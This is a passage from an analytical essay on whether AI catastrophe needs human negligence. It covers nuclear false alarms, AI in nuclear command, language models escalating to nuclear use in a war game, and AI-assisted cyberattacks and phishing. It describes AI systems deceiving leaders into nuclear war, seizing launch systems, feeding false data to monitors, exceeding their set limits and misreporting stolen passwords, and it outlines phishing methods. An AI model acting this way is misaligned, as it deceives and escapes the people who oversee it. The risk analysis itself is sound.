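Perimeter was not AI, and nothing suggests that it ever came close to starting a war. Its defenders argue that it made war less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation even after their own deaths have less reason to fire at the first warning. A careful person could accept that argument, whether or not it is right. Pinker advised against building a "Doomsday Computer", but the Soviet Union had already built something uncomfortably similar after years of deliberation.

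### Two false alarms

The codes prove that an order came from the president. They cannot prove that he had good reason to give it.

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

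An objector can fairly call this a lapse that was easy to fix, since the Air Force later built a separate facility for tests. But the training scenario was never connected to a missile, and it was dangerous because it reached people who were.

The second alarm is harder to blame on anyone. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a siren sounded. The word "Launch" flashed on a screen, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The satellite system showed one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

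Petrov stopped a false report before it reached the officers above him. He had no authority to launch anything, and those officers might have had the same doubts, so no one can know whether he saved the world, as people often say he did.

Some simple arithmetic shows why he was right to doubt it. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that sensors never miss a real attack, and that each type of sensor gives a false alarm one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Then

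P(attack, given a warning) = P(attack) / [P(attack) + P(false warning)]

A warning is false only if there is no attack that day, but attacks are so rare that the formula can leave out this condition.

| Source of the warning | Chance of a false warning per day | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One type of sensor | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two types that fail independently | 1 in 100 million | about 99% |
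| Two types, where one false alarm in ten fools both | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |

The numbers are invented, and in a real crisis an attack would be much more likely than one in a million. But they show how much the American warning system gains from using two kinds of sensor, and how quickly it would lose that benefit if both began to fail together. An officer who believed the sensors failed independently would be 99% sure of an attack when he should be 9% sure. An AI program that checked each sensor separately would not create this problem, but one that merged the radar and infrared data could, because a single fault in the program would affect both.

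### How an AI could mislead the people who decide

RAND's 2025 study of AI and human extinction treats deception as a way to nuclear war in its own right. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its list of three:

- A government deliberately brings AI into the chain of nuclear decisions.
- An AI deceives people into using nuclear weapons.
- An AI gains unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks and at some future time when safeguards are weak.

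RAND offers three alternatives, any one of which might be enough: a government brings AI into its decisions, an AI deceives people, or an AI gets access to the launch systems. The Sociable combines them into one story, which would be more reassuring because all three things would have to go wrong. Only in the first case has someone clearly done what the objection says is necessary.

RAND divides the deception into "hard" and "soft". Hard deception means manipulating signals or technical data, such as by creating a false missile track. This would be difficult for an AI outside the warning system, because it would have to make the radar and satellite data agree. Soft deception means sending messages that gradually convince leaders that a strike is necessary, for example by misrepresenting what an adversary intends. Launch codes don't protect against this, because they authenticate the president's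 orders, not the intelligence that reaches him, which could include a faked recording of a foreign leader. Intelligence agencies have their own ways of checking such evidence, but these are less exact than checking a code.

An AI could also mislead people without intending to. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) points out that software may be good at detecting a missile launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat. Agahi also worries that AI-written assessments could shape decisions while leaving out important uncertainties. Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, came from outside the data on his screen. A short, confident summary might have made it harder for him to think of that argument, especially given *automation bias*,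 the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Time pressure makes each of these problems worse. If an AI cuts assessment from six minutes to one, the president could use the other five to think. But an adversary's forces may also speed up, leaving the president with no more time than before and an assessment that nobody has checked.

There are good replies to all this. RAND researchers looked at six ways AI might cause a major war and concluded that it probably wouldn't do so directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight limits mistakes. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service also doubt that a president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. In any case, the president doesn't have to respond within half an hour. He can wait to see whether anything explodes,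 because submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early.

That last reply suggests a precaution other than keeping AI out. The United States could give up the option of launching before incoming missiles land, which would make a false warning much less likely to start a war, whoever or whatever produced it. Analysts outside government have urged this for years. Others answer that the option strengthens deterrence and does not oblige a president to use it. Successive governments have kept it through the Cold War and since. This precaution has therefore been hard to obtain, even though it is simple to describe and involves only a few decision-makers.

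### Where AI is entering the system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) reports that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across what it calls the nuclear enterprise. American early-warning systems have long used partly automated tracking, with people interpreting the results. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit now plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

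The United States is now replacing much of its NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes an architecture of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and cites an estimate of $154 billion to maintain and modernise it between 2025 and 2034. Defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and want to make more use of commercial ones. Each such link could give an intruder another way in. Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack.

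Some uses of AI here could prevent the next false alarm, so not every use is a blunder. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi describes how AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Software of that kind might have helped Petrov. If it worked and cost little, a government that refused it could be negligent by Hand's test.

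But users also learn to stop checking a tool that is right nearly all the time. In its 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which greatly shortened the work. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. This example from conventional war is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because decisions to use them are far fewer and involve much more senior people. It does suggest that people in the process may not catch a mistake in time.

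The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues against relying on a human in the loop mainly because a president may keep complete authority over the launch and still depend on AI to know what is happening. If decisions also speed up until people can keep pace only by trusting the machine, it becomes unclear how much control they really have. The group adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

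A *fail-safe review* is a periodic, independent and comprehensive check of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. The US Congress ordered one in its defence act for 2022, covering the weapons, the warning system, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out new reviews that take account of AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls for similar precautions in systems close to nuclear weapons, including independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use the software.

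These reviews would at least cover risks that an objector would miss by checking only whether an AI can reach the launch controls, such as an AI writing the president's briefing. But commercial models change every few months, so a review could be out of date soon after the reviewers finish it.

### What governments have promised

Official promises are firmest about the launch decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so together, and it shows that rivals can agree on the minimum the objector asks for. But the agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. It created no inspections, and it did not specify what standard the information given to leaders must meet for humans to be in control.

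The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which would cover the warning as well as the launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, later said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping the human in the loop. These two aims are compatible as long as the faster process leaves the person time to question what the AI produces.

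Congress dealt with the subject in its defence act for 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it to be American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three in particular:

- the functioning of the weapons
- the validation of messages from those in command
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision

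The section stops short of banning AI in nuclear weapons. It uses "should not" rather than "may not", and it contains no penalty and no test for deciding when AI has compromised a safeguard. It also supports the "considered use" of AI to strengthen early-warning networks. All three safeguards either apply after the president has decided or protect the order itself, so an AI that misinformed him would not clearly breach any of them.

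The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, uses stronger words. As introduced, it states that the Pentagon "may not" use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to launch or detonate one. That would make the objector's advice a legal duty, but only for the United States. For each "high-consequence" use of AI, the bill would also require a named human decision-maker with a practical ability to stop it and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand the AI's main recommendations.

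The bill is looser on early warning. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions NC3, but the only nuclear uses the defence secretary must include in that category are targeting and launch. The secretary would decide whether to add an AI that assesses incoming missiles. It is much harder for Congress to write a rule on how far a president may rely on a machine's account of events than to ban a launch by machine.

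### Language models in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence of the advice leaders might get if they consulted language models in a crisis. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in a nuclear war game at King's College London. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

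The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in disputes over alliances, resources, territory or the survival of a regime. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

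The figure that has travelled furthest from the study is 95%, and it is easy to misread. In 95% of the games both sides engaged in nuclear *signalling*, which means alerts, posturing or demonstrations without using a weapon against the enemy. It does not mean that 95% of games included nuclear strikes. Payne reports the more serious steps separately for each model:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
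|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces in the area of the fighting. The last column covers three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one. GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two, but only because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme.

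No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats did little to calm things down, since opponents backed off after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and won none of them. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A government that tested such a model only without a deadline might conclude that it was cautious, and then consult it when missiles were ten minutes away.

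These results shouldn't be read as predictions, because the models were playing a game that somebody had to win, as leaders with set personalities, and nobody would die if they chose badly. A language model may write a reckless president much as a novelist would, without recommending the same action to a real president. Payne didn't have people play the same games, so the study can't show that the models were more warlike than humans would have been. He does cite an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story, because deadlines came with particular scenarios.

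The simulation also gave the models a power that no government proposes to give them. It is relevant to the more ordinary case where a person asks a model for options and then chooses. Payne's games did not measure how the model's advice changes that person's choices, but his results are a reason to test this.

### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

The main purpose of RAND's study was to find out whether an AI could cause human extinction, either by bringing about a nuclear war in one of the three ways RAND describes or by any other means. Vermeer and his two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

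Vermeer and colleagues thought an AI most likely could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would be "cataclysmic", in Vermeer's word, but some people would survive and might rebuild.

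Looking at all the threats together, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to maintain it, so that it could deal with the survivors.

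The four requirements make extinction look difficult, which supports objectors who doubt only that AI could kill everyone. They give less support to the objection that the danger comes from negligence, because an AI could meet the third requirement by deceiving people who were taking reasonable care. A nuclear catastrophe also does not need all four. The 1979 false alarm involved no objective, and software that caused a similar alarm could start a war without being able to outlive its victims.

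*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold. An AI that wanted power would only have to make people stop resisting, not kill everyone at once, and could then take as long as it liked. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered.

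The example shows that conquest can take far fewer deaths than extermination, but the Germans also had an army in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender. An AI would need robots, or people willing to serve it, to do the same job, and the group mostly assumes that it could get them. The group's stronger point is that, by its account, RAND's own report treats both deceiving people with authority over nuclear weapons and taking unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks. RAND declines to call them existential, the group says, only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive.

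## Does the cyber route need someone to leave a system open?

The cyber route runs through many thousands of utilities, farms and factories, some of which have hardly any computer staff. Whether an AI could get into their control systems only where somebody had been careless depends on the way in:

- *Exposure.* The operator leaves a system within reach of the internet, or protects it only with its factory password, against well-known advice.
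- *An unknown flaw.* The attacker uses a zero-day, which the operator could not have known about.
- *A trusted supplier.* The attacker comes in with a software update, a contractor or a maintenance visit that the system needs in order to run.

An attacker can also trick an employee into helping, by phishing or impersonation, and combine that with any of these.

### Exposed controllers

The typical exposed device is a *programmable logic controller*, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or switches. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) calls these controllers the workhorses of factory floors and water utilities. Many were designed when nobody expected strangers to reach them, so they do little or nothing to check who is sending a command.

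In late July 2026, attackers got into controllers at water utilities across the United States and changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer see or control their own equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. In Braham, Minnesota, the attackers briefly shut down the town's well and treatment plant (Cheek, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted over 100 utilities attacked in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran.

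This case best supports the objection. The EPA (2026) and other agencies had already warned water companies in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting this kind of equipment. One security executive told MeriTalk (*CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*) that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been all the attackers needed in Minnesota.

Estimates of how many control systems are still exposed vary widely. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 devices worldwide. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, puts the figure at about 134,000 in early 2026, more than 40,000 of them in the United States. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, counted around 180,000 network addresses in an average month of 2025.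 The three searched for different kinds of equipment. Some of the systems they found will be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and many others run heating or lighting in buildings, which no country depends on for its survival.

Despite years of official warnings, Censys' count rose by 4% between 2024 and early 2026, and Umbelino's was roughly flat. Europe's share of Censys' total fell from 36.5% to 32%, a drop from about 47,000 systems to 43,000. Stricter European security rules may have helped, though Censys cautions that its data can't establish the cause.

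Even when a system is exposed, it can be hard to say whose lapse it was. CISA (2026) warned that the July attackers were using mobile modems that contractors or equipment vendors had sometimes installed without anyone recording them, so even well-run utilities might not know about them. About 70% of the systems in Censys' count are on consumer or mobile networks, where a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller can often identify only the phone company, which has no control over the pump. Manufacturers contribute too. According to Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), one maker whose controllers are common in waterworks shipped them with the same simple password until late 2023. In most of these cases somebody could have taken more care, but that person isn't always the operator and may not know that the utility is at risk.

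### Utilities that cannot afford the advice

Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, says that attackers looking for ways to disrupt American life too often find them in "small communities that lack the resources to defend themselves". ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that she has proposed that Congress put at least $3 billion into cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, partly to replace ageing controls in waterworks. If all of it went to the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, each would get about $60,000.

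Some of the security advice is so easy to follow that lack of money is a weak excuse for ignoring it. Changing a factory password takes minutes, so a town that leaves it in place has been careless, however poor it is.

Other advice is expensive to follow. Umbelino notes that industrial controllers can stay in service for 20 or 30 years. Udinmwen (2026) reports that 42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix, which leaves many utilities to either replace the equipment or isolate it. A remote pumping station may have only a mobile connection, and without it someone has to drive out to check the pumps. A reasonable person with the same budget and the same two employees might well decide to fix the leaking pipes first.

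The state or federal government may be to blame for not funding small utilities when it could. The federal government also cut CISA's staff in 2025 and has cut it further since. But the controller is just as open to an intruder whoever is to blame, and a legislature's failure to fund thousands of small utilities is much harder to correct than a bad password. Blaming government therefore means giving up most of the claim that prevention is easy.

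### Flaws that nobody could have fixed

In November 2026 Google's security researchers revealed that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in vCenter, a program organisations use to manage their servers. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that the group had started by early September. Broadcom, which makes the program, released a fix more than two months later. An organisation that installed every update on the day it appeared would still have been vulnerable until then.

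The objector has two replies. The first is that everybody knows software has flaws, so a careful operator prepares for unknown ones by keeping control systems separate from office computers, watching for odd behaviour and practising how to run the plant by hand. An operator that ignores these precautions may be negligent, but they limit what an intruder can do once inside rather than keep every intruder out. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how many industrial sites rely on a well-defended perimeter because securing each device behind it would cost too much. They call this pragmatic but say it creates a single point of failure. An unknown flaw in the perimeter can therefore expose equipment that the operator had good reason to think was safe.

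The other reply is that the software's maker was negligent. That is sometimes true, but large programs contain many mistakes even when competent people write and test them, and calling every mistake negligent brings back the triviality problem.

### Suppliers that the system depends on

The best-known attack through a supplier is the one on SolarWinds, which makes the network-management software Orion. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion updates, which about 18,000 customers received in 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so the usual signature check would not have revealed the tampering. The attackers then selected victims from among these customers, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They went unnoticed for most of the year, until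 the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools.

SolarWinds's customers had installed updates, as security experts tell everyone to do. The company itself looks more at fault, because a researcher had warned it in 2019 that a very weak password to one of its servers was public, although nobody has shown that the attackers used it. Even if SolarWinds was negligent, its customers had no practical way to discover that, and telling them to "leave nothing open" would not have helped.

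Attackers still go through suppliers because a single break-in can reach many organisations. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026, malicious code planted through a flaw in the web-testing service Optimizely reached 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control technology to water utilities. A security executive quoted by SC Media said the files include customers' individual configurations, which would help anyone planning a more precise attack.

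An operator can't make itself safe by refusing updates, because it would keep every flaw they repair. It can test updates first or wait a few weeks, but each week of delay gives attackers more time to use the flaws that the updates have made public. Two careful operators could reasonably choose differently, and either could be compromised through bad luck.

### Stuxnet

An air gap should stop attackers who come over the internet, whatever flaws they know about. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had one, but in 2010 security researchers discovered malicious software, called Stuxnet, that had crossed it.

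Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it. Stuxnet probably reached the plant on a removable drive or a contractor's computer, because even an isolated plant needs people to bring in files and service its machines. It then looked for the controllers that governed the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. As Umbelino explains, it sent them instructions through the engineers' programming software, from which the controllers already accepted commands. The centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges it had installed.

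Stuxnet shows that an intruder can get into a physically isolated system. Nobody at Natanz had to connect the plant to the internet, the mistake objectors usually have in mind. Stricter rules about drives and visitors might have kept this attack out, but no plant can run for decades without letting in a technician or a file. The false readings also matter, because people won't know to switch off a machine that appears to be working.

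Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but the attack took at least one state, years of work, several zero-days and detailed knowledge of the equipment at Iran's Natanz plant. It spread to around 100,000 computers elsewhere but did almost no damage to them, because its makers had designed it to act only on a set-up like the one at Natanz. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if Stuxnet could do so much damage in secret, a superhuman AI could plausibly take over rival AI companies' systems and later feed false information to the experts who monitor an automated economy. A commenter replied that the scenario would never turn deadly if humans kept real control of dangerous equipment. Stuxnet supports the essay on one point, that people who rely on a machine for information can wrongly believe they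 control it. Its other claims assume an adversary far more capable than the states that attacked Natanz.

One of Stuxnet's tricks has since become more common. In the same SC Media article, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says CISA confirmed that attackers in July 2026 had disabled safety shutdowns while leaving operators' displays looking normal. The controllers they attacked were exposed to the internet, so there was no air gap to cross.

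### What AI changes for attackers

Stuxnet was expensive because few people can find unknown flaws, and they work slowly. AI models have made finding them much cheaper. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Security firms checked 1,752 suspected flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

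AI also carries out more of the attack itself. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a model that sometimes made up passwords and reported them as stolen, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI did or directed much of the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which other investigators link to the Russian service behind the SolarWinds attack, had AI agents rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

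In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had used AI to find and exploit flaws with no human in the loop, which it had not seen before, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A human still built that system and switched it on. But models have also exceeded the limits set for them without an attacker's help, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

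In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens industrial control systems in the United States, in sectors including energy, water and food (NSA, 2026). The warning describes reconnaissance and tool development, so it is evidence of preparation rather than damage.

The change mostly leaves defenders with less time. When a company publishes a fix, a skilled reader can work out from it what was broken, and AI can now do this quickly. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), a Spanish account of Google's findings, describes the case of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers had working AI-made attacks on two of its flaws within a day. Four days later, an attacker who was probably using AI went after hundreds of organisations. A water plant that can stop its equipment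 for updates only once a month, a schedule few people would have called careless in 2020, could then be open to a known flaw for more than three weeks.

### What AI changes for defenders

The same models also help people repair software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Companies using a less powerful public model to check their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, but other companies' figures show a similar pattern. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

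Defenders also have a lasting advantage, because once users install the update that fixes a flaw, no attacker, human or AI, can use that flaw against them. Defenders don't have to fix everything at once. Hackaday notes that of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies had just three days to deal with one recent addition, which is demanding but far more manageable than a list of 95,000. AI-run attacks can also be easier to catch. The tools that Google studied traded stealth for speed and left many traces.

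The weak point is the people who have to fix the flaws once they are found. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic's public record marked only 217 as fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early figures and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company asked people to trust it while withholding details.

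The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic says its count misses flaws that maintainers fix without an announcement, and some of the findings are duplicates or not really flaws. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the flaws. Still, Anthropic's figures suggest that finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has.

When it took a rare expert months to search a program for flaws, a software company could reasonably miss one. If a model can do the search in an afternoon for a modest fee, a company that doesn't run it is careless. AI may therefore make it negligent to miss some flaws that were once excusable. This supports the objector's claim about fault, but it gives less support to the claim that prevention is easy. A browser can update itself overnight, but a controller in a pumping station may wait years for a fix, if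 one exists.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, concludes that defenders can't keep up by hand and will have to use AI agents too. Defending a system this way means giving an AI access to it, which is what the objector hoped to avoid.

### How much harm would follow?

Getting into a control system is a long way from killing large numbers of people with it. The clearest evidence comes from attacks that had physical effects:

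| Attack | Physical effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity supply went off | About an hour |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | About 600 apartment buildings lost heating | About two days |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Low pressure, flooding and notices to boil water | Brief at Braham; longer manual operation at some utilities |

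None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, and Minnesota officials said that drinking water stayed safe. But in 2024 criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later found that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death. No cyberattack on record has caused deaths on a scale close to a catastrophe.

The 2015 attack deprived Ukrainians of at most 1.35 million customer-hours of electricity (225,000 customers for six hours). If all of the roughly 160 million electricity customers in the United States lost power for 30 days, the loss would be about 115 billion customer-hours, or about 85,000 times as much. Even a large power failure kills fewer people than one might expect. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes in Texas, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths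 to the storm as a whole. Deaths would surely rise much faster once water, fuel and food ran out, but nobody has seen that happen across a whole rich country.

To cause a civilisation-wide catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable many kinds of equipment at once and keep them disabled for longer than people could manage without them. It would also have to overcome repair crews, manual controls and help from places that still had power. After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on by hand. Breaking equipment would cause a longer outage than switching it off, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But Stuxnet suggests that an attacker has to know a lot about a machine to break it.

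This record may understate what attackers can do, because most of them were criminals who wanted money or states that feared retaliation, and they may have held back. Even so, in March 2026 Jordan said it had stopped an Iranian attack on the temperature controls of the silos that hold its wheat reserve. An AI with hostile aims might have no reason to fear retaliation.

Control systems also resemble each other more than they used to. Umbelino points out that hundreds of brands of controller use the same underlying software, and that a contractor who makes a mistake at one site has probably repeated it at others. The FBI and EPA suspected something similar in July, when several victims had networks that outside companies had set up in much the same way. An AI that learned one system thoroughly could use that knowledge against many others, and it could study many systems at once. This makes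 it less reassuring that Stuxnet needed years of work on a single target, but so far it is an inference about what AI could do, not something AI has done.

Manual operation can limit the harm even when attackers get in. In the July attacks, the harm at each utility depended partly on whether staff could switch to it, and the FBI and EPA urged utilities to practise it. A town that can run its pumps by hand is safer whether attackers use an exposed controller, an unknown flaw or a corrupted update. But the skill is easy to lose, because a utility that automates its pumps has less reason to employ people who know how to work them.

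## Can careful people be deceived into giving access?

An intruder who cannot find a flaw in a company's software can try to deceive its staff. Some employees hold passwords, approve payments or let in technicians, and an intruder can get access by convincing one of them that a request is genuine. Critics of the negligence objection can therefore reply that an AI would not have to wait for careless people to give it access if it could deceive careful ones.

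### How the deception works

Most social engineering relies on the same few methods. The attacker pretends to be someone whose requests the target normally carries out, such as a manager, a supplier or the IT department. The request seems plausible because it resembles ones the target handles every week. The attacker may set a deadline or ask for secrecy to discourage the target from checking. In slower schemes, the attacker spends weeks winning the target's trust before asking for anything.

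In January 2024 criminals used most of these methods on an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. The employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected *phishing*, a fraudulent message meant to make the reader click a link, hand over information or send money, but was reassured by a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a *deepfake*, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Police believed the criminals had prepared the videos from existing footage. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

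Anyone who calls that employee careless has to say what a careful one would have done. The employee was right to suspect the message, and a few years earlier, a video call with the supposed sender would have been a sensible way to check it.

Besides imitating faces and voices, AI can write *spear phishing* messages in bulk. This is the security term for deceptive messages tailored to their target. Criminals used to have to choose between sending a generic message to thousands of people and researching one person to write something convincing.

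### Trials of AI-written deception

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Each extra layer of detail, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project, raised the odds of a worker choosing "open the link" by 28%. Wrong or vague details made workers suspicious and lowered those odds. The workers knew the emails were fake, and their answers may differ from what they would click on during a busy morning.

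Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, counted clicks on phishing emails among 7,741 employees of a German university. Their program searched the web for a person's email address, summarised what it found, picked a suitable false sender and wrote the message. About 10% of the people who were sent these emails clicked, compared with about 4% for generic ones. When a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, 24% of recipients clicked. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, so an attacker would spend about 30 cents per click with AI, compared with about half an hour of an expert's time per click without it.

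The 10% figure probably understates what an attacker could achieve today. The university had trained its staff and warned them that test emails were coming, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own equipment. They also had the spam filter let the emails through, which would normally inflate the result, but when they tested the filter, it caught only one email in 3,949.

An earlier trial suggested that AI had already matched human experts at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first circulated the results in 2024 and published them in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for a control group's emails. The trial had only 101 participants in four groups, so one person's click could move a group's figure by about four points.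 Czybik's trial is the better guide to how many people would click, though neither trial used models close to the best of late 2026.

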